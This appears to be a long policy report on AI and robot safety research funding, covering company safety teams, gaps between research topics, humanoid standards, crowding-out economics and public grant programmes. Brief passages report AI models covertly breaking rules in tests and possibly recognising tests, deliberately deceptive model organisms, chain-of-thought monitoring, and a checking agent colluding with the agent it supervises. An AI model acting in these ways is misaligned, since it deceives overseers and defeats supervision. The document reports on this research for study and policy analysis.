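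One way to monitor a model is to have a person or a second program check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer for signs of a harmful plan. In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from several AI companies warned that new training methods could make this reasoning unreadable. Keeping it readable may mean giving up some performance, so a company has more reason to do it if its rivals commit to doing the same. Researchers cannot arrange such a commitment without talking to people outside their own company.

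In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both of whom had worked on Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI said it did not fire him over the concerns he had raised with its board.

An outsider cannot settle either dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules covered it. A company may have good reasons for strict rules, because a document about a model's dangers can also reveal how the company built it. But if researchers cannot tell what they are allowed to share, the cautious ones will share less than the rules permit. The three said they feared the company's statements about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

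Public departures are a poor measure of how much research continues. Satisfied employees rarely explain publicly why they stay, and a growing team will lose more people each year even if each person's chance of leaving stays the same. Departures may matter more for recruitment. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an "acrimonious split" between the newly listed company and the safety movement that helped create it. Anthropic drew many of its early safety researchers from that movement and may find them harder to replace.

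### Teams that grew and kept publishing

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team therefore almost doubled while OpenAI's long-term safety staff shrank by half. Both companies faced the same competition, which suggests that their managers' choices explain much of the difference. Google also had a large advertising business to pay for its research.

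The same team has cut back some research for scientific reasons. It had worked on *sparse autoencoders*, which try to break a neural network's activity into separate, recognisable concepts. In March 2025 its interpretability researchers reported that a much simpler method was better at spotting harmful requests, and that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. An outsider who saw only that the project had shrunk might have blamed commercial pressure. The team had already released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight models, so university researchers could continue the work without paying to train their own.

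OpenAI continued to fund research on the safety of advanced AI after it closed its Superalignment team. In September 2025 the company and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, published a method for training models not to break rules covertly. In tests designed to elicit this behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model covertly broke rules 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. The researchers warned that the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised some of the tests.

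At Anthropic, safety researchers have continued to publish even when their findings could embarrass the company. The alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, lists a report from 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during tests and inside the company. Anthropic announced its plan to sell shares seventeen days later. This timing doesn't clearly show that the company acted on principle. A company that cared only about its share price might have delayed the report, but it might also have published before the sale for fear that investors would sue if they learned of the problems after buying.

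Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals, so the company itself treats them as unsolved. It plans to publish its progress towards the goals every year, which will make it harder to abandon the first one quietly.

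### What companies disclose about safety spending

American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not the portion that goes to safety. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, with no separate figure for safety. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus mentions a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" but gives no budget for it. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for potential investors, so the document may understate what its managers would do.

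Anthropic published a better figure in a separate analysis in September. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If safety received the same share of the $9.74 billion, it got about $584 million in six months, more than three and a half times Resolution's record grant.

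The 6% figure is only a rough guide. It covers one week, Anthropic decided what to count as safety work, and it includes applied work on Claude as well as basic research. The research budget also pays for salaries, and safety may have a larger share of the staff than of the computers, because some safety experiments need only small models.

Anthropic's 6% also can't be compared directly with the 20% that OpenAI promised. OpenAI's figure was a share of all the computing power it had secured by a certain date, including what it needed to serve customers, while Anthropic measured a share of what it was using for research.

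The cost of giving safety researchers computing power depends on customer demand. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, noted that Anthropic must make minimum payments to its computing suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity. If customers buy less than expected, letting researchers use the spare machines costs almost nothing extra, so a fall in sales could leave a safety team with more computing power. When sales are strong, giving researchers the same machines could mean losing revenue.

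Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which cost much more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The shortage made each hour of computing that safety researchers used unusually expensive, although Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and could easily have paid.

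Counting safety staff will become less useful if AI takes over more of the research, because a small safety team with plenty of computing power could then do more than a large team without it. Anthropic estimated that AI-led research and development already used about 12% of its research computing during one week in July. Rijo reported that the company expects it may "imminently" reach the point, defined in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically speeds up progress.

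Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and monitor measures such as how computing power is divided. If they publish the share of computing power that goes to safety every quarter, people outside the company will be able to see whether it falls when Anthropic is short of chips.

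## Which safety questions do companies leave out?

Even if every AI company published how much computing power it gives to safety, outsiders would not know which questions its researchers were studying. A company could devote much of it to stopping its own model from giving dangerous advice and none to studying what happens when its agents deal with other companies' agents. Several groups have looked for such gaps by sorting published papers by topic.

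### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one of eleven topics. It counts a paper as a company's if the paper appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there, and as safety research if it could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

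Thirty-one papers were about better ways of using human feedback in training. Another 19 were about interpreting a model's internal computations, 10 about making models behave acceptably on strange or hostile inputs, and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. The other seven topics had 11 papers in total. Only one paper was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave in order to study the problem. None was mainly about multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact) or control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it pursues goals its developer never intended.

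To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues asked how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Training with human feedback helps with all three because the resulting model offends fewer people, is less likely to produce illegal content and follows instructions better.

Companies have less to gain from research on multi-agent safety. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market. If AI agents from several companies caused something similar, it would be hard to tell whose fault it was, so no company would have much of its reputation at stake. Regulators would also struggle to write a rule that made one company responsible.

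Research on model organisms can even hurt the company that does it. It may alarm the public or encourage new regulation. If a company's own experiments revealed a danger before an accident, a court might also be more likely to find the company negligent.

Delaney and colleagues expected both topics to remain neglected without outside money, along with "safety by design". This is the search for new kinds of AI that could be mathematically proven safe, which may take many years and is unlikely to improve current products.

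The explanation works less well for interpretability. Delaney and colleagues thought most customers would not notice progress in it and any commercial benefit would be indirect, yet it was the second most common topic. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's history and values might be the reason. If so, founders' values can matter as much as customer demand.

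### Do other researchers fill the gaps?

If commercial incentives cause the gaps, researchers without those incentives should be filling them. A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, allows a rough comparison. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, although the last of the 2026 conferences had not yet taken place, and identified 2,328 safety papers. At most a tenth of these had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the count mainly describes research done elsewhere.

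| Topic | Three companies, 2022–2024 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and related training | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness and attacks on models | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

The topics match only loosely. For example, the conference figure for human feedback covers papers on both alignment training and supervising models that are hard for people to judge.

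The companies did proportionally more work on human feedback, as the commercial explanation predicts. They also did more on testing for dangerous abilities, which helps them satisfy regulators and decide whether to release a model. Delaney and colleagues still wanted governments and donors to fund such tests, because a company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass.

But multi-agent safety was rare everywhere. If it had been as common in company papers as in the conference papers, a sample of 80 would contain one or two papers on it on average, with a 21% chance of containing none. The search method also partly explains why none were found. Google DeepMind had already built Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate, but the search missed papers like the one on Melting Pot because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked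 the right keywords.

In December 2023, Redwood Research, the donor-funded nonprofit, published the first paper on control as a separate approach. Companies therefore had only seven months to respond before the 2024 count ended. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up the topic if outsiders showed that it was promising.

The comparison is limited because three-quarters of the conference papers date from 2025 and 2026, after the company sample ends, and much safety research never appears at a conference. University researchers are also not fully independent of the companies, since they often study company models and move between university and company jobs.

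Some neglected topics appear to be hard or new, and companies do not appear to be alone in avoiding them. Realistic multi-agent experiments are difficult to set up because they need many agents with different developers and owners. General grants to universities might therefore produce more papers on interpretability but few on multi-agent safety, unless the funder specified the topic.

### Harm after release

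A different kind of gap concerns what happens once people are using a model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or six leading American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. The study divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors.

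By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while universities did most of the work on bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where AI could do serious harm in use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. They found these words in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

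| Subject | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about false answers twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. We would expect this pattern if companies do safety research mainly to improve their products, because false answers annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms the people who receive it.

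The figures for persuasion, flattery and addiction fit that account less well. A company may not want to learn that its chatbot keeps lonely people talking for hours, because long conversations can be good for business. Universities have no such motive, yet they studied these subjects just as rarely. Strauss and colleagues pointed out that companies seldom share their records of how people use their products. Outside researchers may want to study chatbot addiction but lack the conversations they need, so the companies' secrecy may also cause part of the universities' gap.

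These numbers are small, with the companies' rate for misinformation resting on about eight papers. A word search is also a crude way to find research on a subject, and only 18% of the papers that mentioned finance were about safety. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model, and their data contained no full record of OpenAI's much-cited 2022 paper on training with human feedback.

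The journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), covers the same period, which ends a month before OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It therefore excludes any research prompted by that episode.

Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Researchers who worry that a very capable model might act against people tend to study the model itself and pay less attention to how a hospital or an advertiser uses it.

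*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) provides some support for this second cause. It classified 6,442 papers by their vocabulary and found that about 45% used only AI safety terms, 46% used only AI ethics terms, and 9.5% used both. A company that recruits from the safety community may therefore publish little about bias without anyone having decided to avoid the subject. Changing the company's financial incentives would not necessarily fix that, but hiring different people might.

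### Research that companies keep to themselves

Paper counts also depend on what each company chooses to publish and where. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Finke found that the share about safety had fallen steeply at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But a reader pointed out that the count left out a separate Anthropic website where its alignment researchers post much of their work. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which makes its safety share look small.

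The missing Anthropic posts included work on model organisms, a topic Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect. They had allowed for an exception at Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the method.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some results secret. A paper on defending a model against attack may show attackers what they have to get around, so Delaney and colleagues thought research on robustness was especially likely to go unpublished.

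Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the lack of multi-agent research. A company cannot find out alone how its agents will behave among other companies' agents, and a secret result would do little to make those other agents safer. For topics that a company can study alone, secret research may protect its customers, but other developers cannot use the results and outsiders cannot check them.

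The evidence that companies avoid embarrassing findings is mixed. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked an unflattering comparison of its model with a rival's, but Anthropic published its report on Claude's unintended actions. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models for signs of misalignment in 2025 and published the results. The number of published papers does not measure how much companies hold back.

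### A shared fund for multi-agent safety

In June 2026 Google DeepMind helped launch a fund of up to $10 million for outside research on multi-agent safety. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had spent the past decade making "individual AI models more capable, helpful and safe". Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government; and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the fund.

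Companies already run teams of agents that work for a single owner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that agents with different owners are beginning to interact on shared digital systems, which creates risks that remain even if each model is safe. Two shopping agents might each follow their owners' instructions and still settle on prices that hurt everyone else. An agent assigned to check another's work could also collude with it, which would undermine a common method of supervising AI.

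According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, independent and academic researchers could apply until August for up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. The University at Albany's *Scaling AI Safety in Multi-Agent World* describes the call's aim as foundational research on how large groups of agents behave, and tools for monitoring and governing them. Some of this would be basic research done by people outside Google.

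The fund is evidence that a company will sometimes pay to study harm it shares with its rivals. Google DeepMind's own paper "Distributional AGI Safety" helped inspire the call, according to Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, so the company's scientists had already studied the topic. Google also expects to sell agents, and customers may be slow to trust them if they behave badly around other agents.

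But the fund is small. Its $10 million is one-sixteenth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution and would pay for ten awards of the largest size. Google also shared the cost with a philanthropy and a government agency. No other frontier AI company is among the named funders, although any of them could use the published results, which is the free riding expected with a public good. It is hard to tell whether Google would have paid for the research without its partners, or whether they would have done so without Google.

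### Why a walking robot is hard to make safe

An emergency stop cuts the power to a robot arm's motors and locks its brakes, so the arm stays where it is. A humanoid stopped this way would fall, because its computer has to keep correcting its balance.

A humanoid robot can fall quickly when its power is cut. A stiff pole 1.8 metres tall that starts two degrees off vertical will lean past 45 degrees in about 1.3 seconds. A humanoid would fall differently because its knees would probably fold, but a person beside it would still have little time to move. The robot could instead keep its power on while it knelt or stepped away, but its motors, sensors and software would have to work when one of them may have just failed. Showing that a balance controller will work in every emergency is much harder than showing that a switch will.

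Existing safety standards are mostly written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, as IEEE (2025), the engineering association, noted in a report on humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, described how none of three international standards fully covers walking robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial workplaces.

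A new standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Manufacturers and safety engineers began writing it in July 2025 and expect to take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier involved in the work. By June 2026, ISO had sent a draft to its committee for comment. If the work stays on schedule, the standard will appear in 2028, the year Hyundai plans to have Atlas sorting car parts.

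Companies have a commercial reason to help write safety standards for two-legged robots. Buyers currently bear the risk that a fall will injure someone or damage equipment, and the lack of standards is one of the most frequently mentioned barriers to large-scale sales, according to the trade article *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*.

However, the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM warned in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing rules overlook both robots that have to balance and people who aren't trained to use them. Figure, one of the best-funded humanoid companies, plans to put its robots in homes, where there may be children and visitors who never agreed to take the risk.

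### Who studies the injuries?

A safety standard needs evidence about how hard a robot can hit someone without injuring them. For robot arms, much of this evidence came from German institutions that do not sell robots. From 2007, researchers at DLR, the publicly funded German Aerospace Center, crashed robot arms into test dummies to estimate the risk of head and chest injuries. Researchers at the University of Mainz later pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers to find out when pressure became painful. Germany's statutory accident insurers, which employers must pay into, funded the Mainz study. In 2016 ISO used the study's results to set contact limits for robots that work beside people.

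Those limits were intended for contact with a robot that is working normally. An engineer cannot use them to predict what will happen if an entire humanoid falls on a toddler. The studies of falling humanoids described earlier do not help either, because they measured the forces on the robot.

A robot maker could pay for injury tests itself. But its competitors could use any published results to make their own robots safer, and the tests might show that the company's current product is dangerous.

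### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot company Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

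Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* summarises further allegations that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it after they invested. If the second allegation is true, the investors cared enough about safety to want a plan, but their interest did not ensure that the company kept to it.

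Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. News outlets have reported no ruling or settlement since he sued, so his claims remain allegations.

A court may decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without deciding how dangerous the company's robots are. Independent impact tests could measure that danger for both Figure's robots and its competitors', but someone would have to pay for the tests.

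## Does public money add research that companies would not do?

If a government pays to test how badly a falling humanoid would injure a person, robot makers that had already planned to fund the same tests could take the grant and spend their own money on something else. Economists have studied this effect, called crowding out, for decades, mostly in medicine, energy and defence. There is much less evidence about AI safety, because most public programmes in the field are only a few years old.

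### How crowding out works

Even well-meaning officials may fund projects that companies would have done anyway. A commercially promising proposal is less likely to embarrass the official who approved it, but the company would probably have paid for it itself. Wallsten argued in *The R&D Boondoggle* that governments would find it hard to reward officials for choosing differently. His study of American grants to small businesses found that the grants replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar.

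Public money can also lead companies to do more research of their own, an effect known as crowding in. Companies may use published discoveries to decide what to study next, and university grants pay to train students whom companies later hire.

Economists measure the balance by comparing public and private spending. If a government spends an extra $1 million on research in an industry and total research spending rises by $1.3 million, companies have added 30 cents for each public dollar. If the total rises by only $600,000, companies have cut 40 cents for each public dollar. This comparison can mislead because governments and companies are often attracted to the same promising fields, so their spending may rise together even if the grants have no effect on companies.

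David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results and found no consistent answer. In 11 of them, public money replaced private money. This was true of nine of the 19 results for individual firms or parts of firms, but only two of the 14 for whole industries or countries. One possible reason is that industry totals include companies that learn from other people's grant-funded research, while studies of grant winners leave them out.

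Most of these studies looked at government contracts with companies, often for defence. The few that looked at basic research had more favourable results. Two studies of total US spending found that businesses spent more on basic research when the federal government did, although a strong economy could have raised both. Toole found that when the stock of publicly funded basic research in a field of medicine grew by 10%, drug companies' own research spending in that field rose by about 5%, six to eight years later.

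Research since 2000 has more often found that subsidies stimulate private spending. But spending can rise without much more research being done. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research money significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The number of scientists changes slowly, so part of any new money goes to higher pay for people already doing research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

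Suppose companies spend $500 million a year to employ 1,250 safety researchers at $400,000 each. A government then offers $100 million for the same kind of work, and competition for staff raises pay by 10%. The public programme can hire 227 people, but the companies can now afford only 1,136. Total employment rises by 114, less than half the 250 researchers that $100 million would have paid for at the old salary. Company spending hasn't changed, so a study of budgets alone would find no crowding out.

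This problem should ease over time if higher pay attracts more people to the field and grants fund training for new researchers. It matters most for a government that wants results within a year or two.

### Medical grants and private patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) separates the effect of public money from the promise of the field that received it. It uses the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Expert committees score grant applications, and each NIH institute funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. The last application funded is therefore about as good as the first one turned down.

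Luck near the funding cutoff gives some research areas more money than others. If ten applications in one area fall close to the cutoff, about five should succeed. If seven succeed, the area receives a windfall that has little to do with its scientific promise. Azoulay and colleagues compared these windfalls with the patents that drug and biotechnology companies later obtained.

An extra $10 million of NIH money for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The count included companies' patents on related subjects even if they did not build directly on NIH research, so the increase is net of any patents lost because public grants replaced private work.

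Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, the kind of unexpected benefit Nelson described. An analysis of 365,380 NIH grants, reported by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation, found that most of the grants' commercial influence was indirect. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 30.8% produced research that a private company's patent later cited.

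### Returns to the whole economy

Clancy cautioned in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a successful medical programme may not represent public research in general. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) looked more broadly, at the major changes Congress had made since the Second World War to research funding for five agencies: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They looked for changes that the state of the economy did not seem to have caused, then tracked business productivity over the next 15 years.

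Productivity rose gradually after an increase in nondefence research funding, and the effect became clear after eight to 15 years. The numbers of patents, researchers and science doctorates also grew. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that the research returned 140% to 210%, meaning that an extra dollar of accumulated public research raised output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year.

A rough calculation explains the large estimate. The accumulated value of nondefence government research averaged 3.9% of national output, and increasing it by 1% directly raised business output by about 0.06%. An investment of 0.039% of national output therefore returned nearly 0.06% each year, or about $1.50 a year for every dollar invested. The estimate is high partly because the country had invested so little, which is why Fieldhouse and Mertens concluded that the government underfunds such research.

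Companies also raised their own research spending slightly after nondefence funding increased. If public science displaced private science, as Kealey argues, their spending should have fallen. After defence funding increased, companies' research spending rose more at first, but the increase later reversed, and there was little sign of a lasting gain in productivity within 15 years. Military research is often secret, and more of the money went to developing and improving products.

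### How much of this applies to AI safety

The medical evidence suggests that public AI research useful to companies need not reduce the research they do themselves. The NIH paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, so drug companies had a large body of public science to build on. But in AI safety, companies do much more of the research and own the most capable models, so a government grant might produce little that they do not already know.

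Patents and productivity are also poor measures of success in safety. A study showing that a robot could fracture a child's skull may save lives without leading to a patent, and productivity statistics would not include a disaster that research prevented. The economic studies could therefore miss most of the value of safety research, although we cannot use them to estimate how large that value is.

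Delay is a more serious problem. Research that takes eight to 15 years to raise productivity could still be worth funding, but AI companies may have replaced their models many times by then. The delay matters less for questions that will also apply to later systems, such as what a mathematical proof can guarantee about a machine's behaviour.

The defence results raise a concern about secrecy in AI safety research. Governments increasingly treat AI safety as a national security issue, and some findings about weapons or cyberattacks are dangerous to publish. Secret work may protect a country from attack, but university researchers and companies cannot build on it. Military funding does not always have this drawback, as DARPA showed by lending robots to universities.

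### American grants with a donor's help

The NSF, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, began a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. It offered about $20 million over two rounds, with part of the money coming from Coefficient Giving. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million.

Applicants had to explain how they would show that a whole system was safe, including in conditions unlike those in its training. The first awards totaled $10.9 million, and several went to research on machines that move. A University of Virginia project, for example, aimed to generate dangerous traffic situations so that driverless cars could learn to handle them.

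The programme's last deadline for new proposals was in January 2024. Some of its multi-year projects are still running, and their results are appearing as separate papers, so it is hard to judge the programme as a whole. It does show that a donor and a government can share the cost of work that perhaps neither would have funded on the same scale alone.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and does its own research, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside researchers who study alignment. The project also offered them £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

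The Alignment Project says its first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, about £450,000 each on average. GovCon Exec reported in February 2026 that the researchers were in eight countries. The money came from governments, donors and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant was equal to about a fifth of the first round.

Granted AI, a business that helps people apply for grants, put the number of applications at more than 800, of which about one in thirteen succeeded. That suggests markets and donors had left many researchers without enough funding, but some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, and others may have found money elsewhere. Someone could compare applicants just above and below the cutoff, as Azoulay and colleagues did for medicine, but with only about 60 awards, the comparison would probably be too small to reveal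 much.

The first projects are less than a year old, so their results cannot yet show whether the money was well spent. A second round was due to open in summer 2026. The institute has a separate £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI security and safety, according to DIGIT.

The people who ran the Alignment Project have already had a larger effect outside government. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, left in 2026 to start Resolution, the nonprofit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the project's first round. Researchers from the institute's alignment team joined him, and Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

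Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and that the institute had been his favourite job, so his departure is weak evidence that government drives good researchers away. The institute gave the team a place to develop its ideas before a donor paid to expand the work. But the institute lost people who knew the grant holders and their research.

### Safeguarded AI

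ARIA, the British research agency, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that could check another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical description of the world. For example, a gatekeeper for a power grid would allow an action only if it could prove that the chance of a blackout would stay below an agreed limit.

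This required a lot of basic research. Mathematicians first had to work out how to describe uncertain events precisely enough for a computer to check proofs about them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on this problem by independent researchers and at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa. A company would have trouble selling such mathematics, and Delaney and colleagues had expected this kind of "safety by design" to remain neglected without outside money.

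The programme has since changed direction. Its stated aim is now to use groups of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machines they control. Machine learning is no longer one of its main parts, and it is offering new funding for cybersecurity. At least 11 of the theory projects remain active and at least seven have closed, though some may have closed only because their grants ended.

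ARIA's project list gives no reason for the change. One likely reason is that commercial models have become much better at writing proofs, so a public programme has less need to train its own. If so, the change was sensible, because ARIA avoided paying for something companies were already doing. But the change also moved the programme closer to practical uses that a bank or power company might pay for.

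### Britain's October 2026 plan

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a much larger package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four security programmes:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems
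- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences

These add up to £415 million, as EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) calculated. Most of this money will not pay for basic research. The two cyber programmes will mainly build and use defences. The biosecurity lab will begin by trying to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

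The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute is the part most likely to support safety-relevant basic research. It must also pay for tests of new models and work on technical standards, and the government did not say how it would divide the money. Even if all of it went to basic research, it would be only 29% of the £415 million.

Companies would probably not have done all of the biosecurity work themselves. A vaccine against a germ that nobody has yet released has few customers, so a drug company may prefer to wait for an outbreak. The public money could therefore add research, even though much of the work is applied.

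OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million of support. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that this would be credits and access to models, with no cash. Anthropic will also provide technical support. The credits cannot pay the lab's staff, and they may cost the companies much less than £200 million, especially if the lab uses computers that would otherwise be idle.

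The plan is six weeks old and has no research results yet. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, and the government hopes donors will contribute too.

### How the sums compare with company spending

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day. The table shows how long the company would take to spend each programme's budget at that rate, with a pound worth about $1.33.

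| Programme | Budget | Status in December 2026 | Equivalent Anthropic spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million | Application rounds over | 9 hours |
| Alignment Project, first round (UK) | £27 million | Projects under way | 16 hours |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Continuing with a new aim | 35 hours |
| AI Security Institute, extra funding (UK) | £120 million | Announced in October | 3 days |
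| All four security programmes in the October plan (UK) | £415 million | Announced in October | 10 days |

The last row includes the £120 million for the institute. Public funding looks especially small in this comparison because most of Anthropic's research budget goes to making its models more capable. If safety received 6% of the budget, the same as its estimated share of research computing in one week of July, the company spent about $3.2 million a day on it. The Alignment Project's first round would equal 11 days of this spending, and the institute's extra funding would equal about 50 days.

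Small grants can still fund research that company budgets do not. A mathematician who needs no large model can work for years on £450,000, and can choose a question that would never improve Claude. Public programmes of this size cannot do much for researchers who need to train their own large models.

### Where public funding falls short

Governments often take a long time to award grants. The Alignment Project announced its first awards almost seven months after its launch, while Resolution secured its grant from Coefficient Giving in six weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because a donor dealing with one well-known team has less to do than officials reading hundreds of proposals. A public competition also gives unknown researchers a chance. But if a new model raises an urgent question, seven months may be too long to wait for funding.

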